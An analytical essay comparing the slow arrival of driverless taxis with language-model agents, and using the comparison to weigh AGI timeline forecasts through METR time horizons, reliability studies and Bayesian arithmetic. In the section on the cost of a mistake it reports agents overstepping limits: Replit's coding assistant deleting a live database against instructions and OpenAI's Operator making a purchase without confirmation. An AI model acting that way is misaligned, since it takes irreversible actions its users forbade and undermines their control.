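In August 2026 Waymo argued publicly against end-to-end models, because engineers can't easily tell why a single network made a decision. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) noted that the safety standards Waymo wants would also raise the bar for its newer rivals. Tesla and Wayve, which need investors to believe that Waymo's head start won't last, argue that simple designs usually win once they get enough data and computing. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate, and notes that Wayve's supposedly single model includes a separate "safety expert" part. The designs seem to be converging, and Waymo still uses hand-written limits to check what its networks propose.

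### Did the new method end the stall?

If hand-built software caused the stall, driverless service should have come after the switch to learned planning. The dates fit that explanation poorly for the first city and much better for later ones.

| Date | Software | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Google researchers invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models | Waymo runs cars in Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel |
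| Late 2010s to 2020 | Waymo and Tesla use networks for perception and older techniques for prediction and planning | Waymo opens to the public in Phoenix |
| 2023 | Tesla releases its first version with an end-to-end network | Tesla's cars still need a driver |
| 2024 | Waymo presents a design with transformers at every stage, trained end to end | Waymo serves four cities |
| 2025 | Waymo describes the large model behind its commercial fleet | Waymo ends the year in five metropolitan areas |
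| 2026 | Waymo and Tesla both use learned planning | Waymo reaches 15 areas, and Tesla removes its supervisors in some cars |

Waymo therefore probably launched in Phoenix with software that was still mostly the older kind. Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025) dates the first cars with nobody behind the wheel to 2017, three years before the paid public service. Those years of gradual improvement and testing in one place were enough to produce a driverless taxi service with mostly older methods, including hand-built planning.

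Tesla's record also counts against the idea that the new method was enough. According to Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis*, one independent test in 2024 found that Tesla's software needed human help about every 13 miles, a year after the company moved to an end-to-end network. Tesla began its taxi service in 2025 with an employee in every car. However, Tesla's cars have no laser scanners, so its delay may be due as much to limited sensing as to any weakness in learned planning.

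Waymo's expansion is better evidence for the new method. Hawke and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a learned driver could move to new places with relative ease and that no older design could. Waymo took just over five years to go from one metropolitan area to five, but it added ten more in the first ten months of 2026, after the change in method. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that AI breakthroughs had been critically important and that a successful service would not have been possible in 2015. He also described the progress as gradual learning, with no single moment when transformers solved the problem.

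The new software probably made Waymo's expansion easier, but over the same years Waymo also gained more cars, more money and a longer safety record, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the software contributed. In 2024 Waymo had only a few hundred cars, Jaguars rumoured to cost more than $100,000 each, and could hardly have served 15 areas with any software. It is also unclear exactly when Waymo changed its software. It presented the new design in September 2024, but the next month its head of research still spoke of "an opportunity to build" a Waymo foundation model, according to Waymo (2024).

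Large learned models haven't ended the failures either. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in May and again in November 2026, after the company had described the model its fleet uses.

People who argued that the stall did not reflect on deep learning were partly right, since most driving decisions in those years came from other methods, but they seldom asked why. Engineers at rich companies with many neural network experts had every reason to use those networks for planning if they worked. Dolgov told Understanding AI that Waymo had been "bumping up against a ceiling" with the early techniques, and that transformers later helped with exactly the parts that had been stuck. Progress in driving was therefore a reasonable guide to what deep learning could do in about 2018, but a poor one to what it could do a few years later.

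A forecaster who accepts this has to date the relevant regime from around 2017 or later, not 2012. Moving a starting date to leave out a failure is suspicious, but some evidence for the later date came before the outcome was known. In 2019, while running Tesla's program, Karpathy said that writing the rules by hand was "going to quickly plateau", and he expected learned prediction and planning to replace it. The stall still provides some evidence under the later date, because a forecaster who believed in deep learning in 2016 also needed to know that the networks of the day couldn't plan, and few of the optimists did.

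### Tens of hours against millions of miles

Even the newer software seems to need a great deal of experience to learn, which researchers call poor sample efficiency. A person can often pass a driving test after about 50 hours of practice. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours by the more cautious count, or about 9,000 times as many. This ratio seems to support the claim that current AI lacks some basic ability that people have.

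The comparison leaves out nearly everything the learner already knows. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, learning how objects move, what people want and why a lorry might stop in the road. The learner spent many of those hours in traffic, as a passenger or on foot. Counting all 100,000 hours reduces the ratio from 9,000 to between four and five. Networks can also learn by observation. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some networks only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car, and estimated that ten miles of observation helped as much as two or three miles of demonstration.

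But this correction is too generous to the networks. The ones in the scaling study were given the positions and speeds of everything around the car, so their 447,000 hours didn't include learning to see. And if childhood counts as preparation, so does a language model's training on a large part of what people have written. Models such as EMMA start with that training, yet according to Dolgov they still fall far short of what a driverless car needs. General knowledge may be necessary, but it hasn't yet enabled a network to learn to drive safely in a few weeks of practice, as a person can.

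The fleets' mileage also serves purposes other than learning. Waymo drove most of its driverless miles as a taxi service, and those miles also provide evidence of safety. A driving examiner can pass a person after less than an hour because the authorities know how safely millions of earlier drivers drove after passing the same test. A new kind of driver has no such history, so it would need a long record of its own however quickly it learned to drive.

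Comparing how quickly people and self-driving cars learn from a particular mistake may be fairer, because that depends less on what each knew beforehand. Most people who had once driven between cones into a closed lane would not do it again, but Waymo's cars did, even after a recall. Waymo maintains that there is no substitute for driverless miles. It has an interest in saying so because it has the most of them, but the claim is also what one would expect if its software still learns slowly.

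## The comparison with language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

A language-model agent uses the same kind of network as a chatbot, but it carries out a whole task instead of just answering a question. For example, it might search files, write code, run it and correct what goes wrong. Some people in the industry called 2025 the year of agents, and people who had followed driverless cars had heard similar claims before.

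### Who compared agents with cars

In a January 2024 essay, Karpathy presented self-driving as a preview of AGI. A year later Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covered driverless cars, thought the mood in AI felt a lot like that of the driverless industry in 2018. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), he recalls his excitement at Waymo's 2018 minivan announcement, when he believed large-scale service was close. Also in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools.

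Karpathy made his case at greater length to Patel that October, when he said he preferred to speak of the "decade of agents". He wanted an agent to work like an employee or an intern, and he thought that would take about ten years because agents couldn't remember what people told them, use a computer well or handle enough kinds of data besides text. He based the estimate on intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people make predictions about AI.

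A few days later, the blogger thezvi replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade "seems like an eternity". He traced their disagreement to Karpathy's assumption that AI would keep improving at about its past rate. He thought AI was already speeding up AI research and would do so more and more. That argument doesn't apply to self-driving cars, because a car that drives better doesn't help anyone write driving software.

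Lee's comparison is still hard to test. Less than two years have passed since he made it, which corresponds to early 2020 for the car industry. Waymo was then raising $2.25 billion, and Uber, Lyft, Argo and Cruise were still working on self-driving cars. The money invested in AI since January 2025 therefore doesn't refute him. A more useful question is how agents differ from cars, and whether those differences have mattered so far.

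### The cost of a mistake

A self-driving car's mistakes can kill people, unlike most of a chatbot's mistakes, which waste a little time. Karpathy accepted that this difference matters, saying that the gap between demonstration and product is large where failure does serious harm, and that in many jobs it does not. But he put serious software in the same group as driving, because one careless line of code can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which users accept whatever the model writes.

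Patel supposed that human drivers make a mistake about every 400,000 miles, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. He then noticed that agents would also reach their next mistake sooner, because they work so fast. Driving 400,000 miles at 30 miles an hour takes about 13,300 hours. If an agent made one disastrous mistake in that many hours of human-equivalent work, a company running 1,000 copies day and night at human speed would see one about every 13 hours.

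The number of those disasters depends on how many mistakes people catch first, as Christiano said of software in 2023. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where it takes effect at once. They think human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their unreliability.

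They also list failures that occurred without it. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. So Karpathy's comparison fits agents that work unattended, and a company can start using agents that way simply by no longer reading what they produce.

### Common sense from pretraining

Patel's next objection was that driverless-car companies spent much of the decade building reliable perception and some common sense almost from nothing, while today's models acquire a lot of both in pretraining, the initial training on a vast collection of text and often images. If so, putting an agent into a new job should be like moving a present-day robotaxi to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. The comparison is more encouraging now than when Patel drew it, because Waymo added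 ten new areas in ten months of 2026.

Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models could do without being trained specifically for it. He conceded that a special-purpose system such as a self-driving car may be harder to build in one way, because it isn't a by-product of something more general. But he thought language models still had many gaps.

While writing nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, Karpathy made his own version of a standard component, and the models he was using kept trying to put the standard one back. thezvi had noticed the same behavior and attributed it to expectations too strong for the user's explanation to overcome. The task was unusual but not especially difficult, like Koopman's example of a pedestrian leaning on a stop sign. Karpathy and thezvi were both describing models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

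The Princeton study provides newer evidence, covering models up to mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same request in different words, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which a person would treat as identical. Many of the models' success rates changed with the wording, although the latest models generally did somewhat better than earlier ones. Pretraining evidently supplies a great deal of common sense, but not yet enough for agents to perform equally well however a request is phrased.

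### Speed, size and copying

Patel guessed that the networks in cars were limited to tens of millions of parameters because they had to react quickly on an on-board computer. Language models in data centres don't face this limit. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but added that agents doing office work on a huge scale would also meet some limits on speed, because somebody has to supply the computing.

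Karpathy conceded an even larger difference in how easily the two technologies can be copied. Each new robotaxi requires another car, while another session with a language model costs very little, and he said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. Waymo took almost six years to expand from one city to ten, whereas an AI company can offer a new model to customers everywhere on the same day.

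A model can be available to every customer and still fail for some, because each has its own databases, formats and habits. Rabanser and colleagues tested a small part of this problem. In one test they renamed tools, reordered data and changed date formats, and in another they made one operation in five fail. Most models scored close to the maximum on both, whereas a robotaxi of 2018 would have had serious trouble with relabelled streets. The researchers acknowledge that the changes were mild compared with what an agent would meet in a new company, but the result supports Patel.

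Karpathy's remaining point concerned how society would respond to agents. People have put traffic cones on Waymo's cars to stop them, and he expected people to obstruct agents in some similar way. He also expected agents to raise questions of law and insurance, and to have hidden human helpers, as the cars do. These things can delay deployment without affecting capability, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

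### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measurements of language-model agents' reliability come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has both people and models attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, however long the model itself takes.

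Half the time is a low standard. Nobody would board a car that finished half its trips, so the comparison with driving depends on how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

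0.5^(t/h)

If an agent's failure rate is constant over time, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Its horizon at any success rate p is h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5), where h is its horizon at 50%. The horizon is 0.322 of h at 80% and about a seventieth of h at 99%, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 5.2 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

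METR's figures for two models from Anthropic allow a comparison.

| Model | Measured at 50% | Measured at 80% | Constant-hazard prediction at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | At least 5.2 hours |

The 16-hour figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is a lower bound, because METR considers estimates above that unreliable on that set of tasks. If the true value is higher, the model falls even further short of the prediction. The 80% figure is available only secondhand, from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relays a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick.

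Between those two models, the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold in little more than a year. The stricter standard gives much shorter horizons, but they have kept growing. Unlike the carmakers, forecasters underestimated progress. According to Blockchain.News, a panel with good forecasting records had not expected an 80% horizon of three to four hours until the end of 2026, but a model reached it in late May.

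In January METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. But as models came to solve nearly all the tasks, the results depended more on how METR analysed the data. In March METR (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

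Ord gave up the idea of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve with a shape parameter, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as a task goes on if k is below 1. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he was persuaded because every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6.

The change makes little difference at 50% but a very large one at 99%. The table shows both versions applied to a model with a 16-hour horizon.

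| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

At an 80% success rate, the measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes falls between the two predictions, as does the earlier model's 15 minutes. At 99%, nobody knows which prediction is closer. Ord reports that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

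There are two good reasons to agree. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row to show a 99% success rate, and the larger set has only 228 tasks across all lengths. The fitted curve also gives absurd results when extrapolated that far. Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for people, who succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks in METR's tests. His formula would give people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second.

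Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Ord also drew the wrong conclusion about what happens during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, so that an agent never fails at them, and the other half are hard, so that it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work. It then completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The risk of failure appears to fall with each hour, even though it stays constant within every task, because the agent fails only at hard tasks and a growing share of those still in progress are easy.

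Giving an agent the same task several times helps to distinguish these explanations. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, models that repeated one of METR's tasks succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao found no evidence in the repeated runs that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that failure becomes more likely, although this rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

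An agent that fails at a fifth of its tasks needs supervision on all of them, unless it always fails at the same ones and somebody can tell which those are, in which case it can do the rest alone. Waymo did something similar when it chose where its cars would operate. A time horizon is an average over all tasks of a given length, so it can't show whether a company could separate the tasks in an office job this way.

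### How long a nine takes an agent

Horizons can also be converted into Karpathy's nines. If the failure rate is constant, adding a nine of reliability on a task of fixed length requires the horizon to grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. If k is 0.6, it requires 46-fold growth, or 5.5 doublings. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that they were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026.

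| Doubling time of the horizon | Time per nine, constant failure rate | Time per nine, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 39 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 20 months |

Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla work out to 20 to 30 months per nine. On the most favourable assumptions, agents gain a nine about twice as fast as Tesla's cars did. With the curve Ord now prefers, they gain one at about the top of Tesla's range. Agents' progress therefore looks fairly ordinary when measured in nines, though it looks extraordinary at a 50% success rate. Zhao's objection doesn't alter these numbers, because they depend only on how the average success rate falls with task length, whatever the cause. But calculating them requires assuming that a curve fitted mostly to success rates well below 99% still holds above 99%, which nobody has tested.

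### Consistency and knowing when to ask

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more directly. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service requests. Each model tried each task five times. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones, while accuracy improved much more.

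That looks like the car industry's experience, in which systems got much better without getting good enough, but part of it results from the scoring. Consistency on each task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a new model solves half its attempts at a task that its predecessor never solved, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0 even though it has improved. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat while agents get better. The researchers defend measuring reliability separately from ability, but acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective.

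Their results on confidence matter more for the comparison with cars. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that the confidence they report is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that is right on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one can be perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which fifth of its work is wrong. On the general tasks, the models' ability to tell their own successes from their failures has not noticeably improved, and in some of the latest models it has got worse. An agent that can't tell when it has failed won't ask for help, like a robotaxi that misreads a scene with complete confidence, so its user has to check all of its work or trust all of it.

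The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. Serious violations were rare, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. But the study tested each set of tasks with only one kind of agent software, and 26 requests are far too few to measure how often rare catastrophic errors happen. The aviation standard the study cites is one such error in a billion flight hours.

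### Assistance and autonomy

Coding assistants, like Level 2 features in cars, need a person to supervise them, but the supervision can take much less time. A driver using Level 2 assistance has to watch for the whole trip, so an hour's drive still takes an hour of someone's time. A reviewer can wait until a coding agent has finished, and may then check the work in much less time than it would have taken to do it.

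Suppose a task takes an expert 16 hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and checking an attempt takes two hours and catches every failure. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the expert will need two checks on average, or four hours. If the agent always fails at the same half of such tasks, the expert checks once and does the task by hand if the agent failed, which takes ten hours on average. In both cases, the agent saves time as long as a check takes less than eight hours.

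In Zhao's paper, for example, AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and Zhao then checked the proofs and results. This arrangement suits mathematics and code because they are usually easier to check than to produce.

Language-model agents have done less well on tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a broader set of tests, including some of these tasks, on 20 November, the day METR updated its chart. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. On tasks with checkable answers, the best models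 could by then finish about a week's worth of human work, Faisal reports. Kapoor told reporters that the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

AI companies train their models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the solutions that pass an automatic check. This works well in coding and mathematics, but much less well where success is vague or takes months to establish. If slow feedback also held back self-driving cars, choosing a research direction should be harder to automate than writing code, as it has been so far.

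### Whether supervised use is enough

A forecast of large effects from AI may not depend on agents working alone, because people with AI assistants could get enough done even if every agent still has a supervisor. Driving has no real parallel to this.

The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share is very uncertain. But Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions did not drive the work, though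 METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

If that is right, assistance alone has had an effect that driver assistance never had on driving. Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, citing the need to keep it from competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic's employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Writing code faster may not shorten the wait for experiments to finish.

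In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the report moved many people towards earlier dates, and that even METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. thezvi changed his own view only slightly, having argued against Karpathy a year earlier that AI was already accelerating AI research. The report supports him on that point, but it doesn't show how soon an agent could do the job of Karpathy's imagined employee, since that depends on judgment and reliability, which the index doesn't measure.

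The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from data about work inside OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real-world work. By his account, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

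Naam and METR could both be right, because one describes the length of job a model can finish by itself and the other describes the speed of a whole company that uses models as helpers. Naam's data cover only a few months and include little or nothing from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparably detailed data. Data from real work also share a weakness with California's disengagement counts, because if employees hand over harder jobs as the models improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

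## How far the case should move a forecast of general AI

In 2019, driverless cars were among the best cases for studying how deep learning performs outside the laboratory. By late 2026, language-model agents provide more direct evidence, but only a few years of it, while the cars have a longer record of an impressive system slowly becoming dependable. Forecasters have to guess how much that record should count in a forecast of AGI, because nobody can measure it, but a calculation can show which guesses matter.

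### Fast products and slow ones

A forecaster might consider two views of AI equally likely. On the fast view, an impressive demonstration usually becomes a product within five years, and on the slow view it usually takes more than ten. If the forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 on the fast view and 10% on the slow one, the overall forecast is the average, 25%.

Google's car passed its Nevada driving test in 2012, and the public could hail driverless taxis in ten cities about 14 years later. The fast view allows for exceptions, so a wait that long doesn't refute it. But if 20% of applications would take that long under the fast view and 80% would under the slow view, the driving record is four times as likely under the slow view. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio, so even odds become four to one, and the probability of the slow view rises from 50%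 to 80%.

An 80% probability for the slow view would be right for a technology just like driving, but a forecast of AGI needs a discount. A simple method is to estimate the chance that AGI will follow the same pattern as driving, then weight the 80% by that chance and the original 50% by the remainder. If the chance is 25%, which is a high discount, the probability of the slow view rises to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50%, or 57.5%. If the chance is 75%, a low discount, it rises to 72.5%.

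The ratio also depends on what counts as a product. Paid driverless service in one city came about eight years after the Nevada test, which is between the waits the two views predict. The last two columns assume that an eight-year wait is only twice as likely on the slow view as on the other.

| Chance that AGI follows the pattern of driving | Slow view (ten cities) | AGI by 2036 | Slow view (one city) | AGI by 2036 |
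|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% (high discount) | 57.5% | 23% | 54% | 24% |
| 75% (low discount) | 72.5% | 18% | 62.5% | 21% |
| 100% | 80% | 16% | 67% | 20% |

The forecast doesn't drop below 16% even without a discount, because this forecaster thought AGI could arrive by 2036 on the slow view too. Someone who gave AGI by 2036 a 50% chance on the fast view and no chance on the slow one would also start at 25%, but would drop to 14% if they applied the low discount and counted ten cities as the product. The stall in self-driving cars therefore matters most to people whose early dates for AGI depend on products quickly following demonstrations.

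The calculation is valid only if the original 25% doesn't already account for the delay in self-driving cars. Anyone who made a forecast recently had probably heard about the delay, and Christiano's 30% for 2033 explicitly allowed for it. Applying the likelihood ratio to such a forecast would count the same evidence twice.

### Stretching a forecast by the delay

Flyvbjerg proposes correcting optimistic railway budgets by adding the usual overrun, and a forecaster can adjust predicted waiting times the same way. A carmaker that promised in mid-2016 to deliver driverless cars in 2021 was predicting a wait of at most five and a half years. Driverless cars reached the first city after 4.3 years, or 0.8 times the predicted wait, and the tenth after about ten years, or 1.8 times.

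The next table applies these multipliers to two AGI forecasts. The first comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. The second forecast comes from leaders of AI laboratories, some of whom expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The table uses the later end of that range, 2030.

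| Promise and milestone | Multiplier | 2050 becomes | 2030 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carmaker in mid-2016 for 2021, one city | 0.8 | 2045 | 2029 |
| The same promise, ten cities | 1.8 | 2069 | 2033 |
| The same promise, anywhere a person can drive | Over 1.9 | 2072 or later | 2034 or later |
| Musk in December 2015 for two years later, anywhere a person can drive | Over 5.5 | 2158 or later | 2048 or later |

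The experts' date can move five years earlier or more than a century later, depending on which promise and which milestone the forecaster chooses. The most suitable milestone depends on the definition of AGI. The institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so the nearest equivalent is a car that can drive anywhere, and the multiplier for that milestone is still growing. Sarma and colleagues require AGI to do most economically valuable work, but not all of it, which seems closer to service in ten cities.

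Changing the definition alone can move a forecast just as far. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

A multiplier also applies best to forecasts by the same kind of person whose errors it measures. The carmakers and Musk had something to sell, so their errors are a fairer correction for laboratory leaders than for a survey panel. Musk's multiplier would move the leaders' forecast from 2030 to about 2048, close to the 2047 that the institute's superforecasters expected. The panel may, in effect, already be discounting the industry's dates that heavily. Christiano had nothing to sell when he made his forecast in July 2023, and the wait for ten cities was about 1.25 times his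 median. That multiplier would move a forecast of 2050 to 2056, although one forecast is a very small sample.

Predicted dates for AGI have been getting closer, whereas Musk's dates for self-driving cars kept slipping. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys conducted a year apart. This doesn't necessarily make the AGI forecasts more reliable, because predicted dates for driverless cars also moved much earlier before those forecasts failed.

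### Seventy failed years or fourteen

Davidson designed his model for a forecaster who knows that people have been trying to build AGI but has no view on how close they are. Let p be the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. With his usual settings, the forecaster starts as if one success had turned up in 1/p earlier years of trying. Each failed year adds one to that imaginary record, so after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is

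1/(1/p + n)

The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m/(1/p + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for p is 1/300, within a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. Counting from 1956, 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or about 4%. Epoch AI's summary of his work, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives 4% as the value of p itself, apparently by mistake. A p of 4% would make AGI look far easier than Davidson thought.

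The next table starts from the end of 2026 and gives the chance of AGI in the following ten years.

| First-year chance, p | Counting from 1956 (70 failed years) | Counting from 2012 (14 failed years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% |

At the central value of p, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 370 counting from 1956 and 1 in 314 counting from 2012, so the start date makes little difference. Someone who thought AGI would probably take centuries isn't surprised by 70 years of failure, so ignoring 56 of them hardly changes the forecast. People who start the count in 2012 usually believe that deep learning is better than any earlier method, and that belief raises p, which matters more than the start date.

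The stall in driverless cars can't count as extra failed years, because the model tracks only whether AGI has arrived, and n already includes every year without it. But the stall could affect p. A forecaster counting from 2012 might have set p at 1/50. If they concluded from the stall that deep learning was harder to turn into working systems than it had seemed, and lowered p to 1/100, their ten-year forecast would fall from 13.7% to 8.1%.

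Davidson's own reference classes make that cut harder to justify. The class he considers most informative is ambitious technologies that a serious field of science or engineering set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Self-driving cars arrived later than executives promised, but they took 34 years to get from the Navlab's first trips in the park to Waymo's public service in Phoenix, less than half that median. Even if it takes until 2060 for cars to drive themselves everywhere, adding them to the list can't raise the median.

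The stall could also make AGI look slightly nearer by moving the start date later. If the networks of 2012 couldn't plan a car's path, the relevant regime may not have begun until about 2017. With p at 1/50, that change raises the ten-year chance of AGI from 13.7% to 14.7%.

The most natural way to account for the stall is to lower the weight on a new regime. Davidson's central estimate gives 85% weight to a start in 1956 and 15% to a start in 2000. A forecaster could similarly divide belief equally between an old regime (1956, with p at 1/300) and a new one (2012, with p at 1/50), which gives a forecast of 8.2%. If the driving record is twice as likely without a new regime as with one, the new regime's weight drops to a third and the forecast to 6.3%. Also lowering p because of the stall would count the same evidence twice.

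All these percentages are low partly because the model leaves out evidence about how capable AI has become. Davidson lists this as a weakness, and there is much more such evidence in 2026 than there was in 2021. His results also depend heavily on how he measures effort. The probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in the number of researcher-years, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. The model is a poor source of final probabilities, but it does show how much of a disagreement comes from p and how much from the start date. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* therefore went too far in calling it useless on the grounds that a "first trial" of AGI isn't a clear-cut event.

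### Other fields that deep learning entered

The likelihood ratio of four depended on a guess that 20% of AI applications would take as long as driving even if the fast view were right. Other applications of deep learning offer a rough check on that guess.

Radiology is the closest parallel to driving. In 2016, Hinton predicted that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five or ten years. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis.

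On that narrower reading his forecast looks much better, since programs can match specialists at finding particular problems in particular kinds of scan, much as a self-driving car may drive well in only one suburb. But a radiologist also decides which scans are worth doing, compares them with the patient's history, and is responsible for the diagnosis.

Computer Go, unlike self-driving, advanced faster than expected. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, less than two years later. The actual wait was about 0.2 times Coulom's estimate, and applying the same multiplier to the experts' AGI forecast would move it from 2050 to 2031. Go doesn't justify moving a forecast that far, but pushing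 one back because of driving uses the same method.

Since 1994, researchers have competed in a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, with their programs tested on shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for many of the proteins. DeepMind released the program and a large database of predicted structures the next year, and biologists were soon using both widely. Neural translation also became a product quickly. Researchers published convincing results in 2014, and Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016.

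Translation programs still made plenty of mistakes. They were good enough for a tourist reading a menu, but human translators kept much of the work of translating witness statements because courts can't rely on clumsy translations.

Of the four applications that had to become products, translation and protein structure did so within about two years, while driving and radiology were slow. Since two of the four were slow, 20% looks like a low guess for the probability of a stall under the fast view. If that probability were 40%, and the probability under the slow view were still 80%, the likelihood ratio would be two instead of four, and self-driving cars would be weaker evidence for the slow view.

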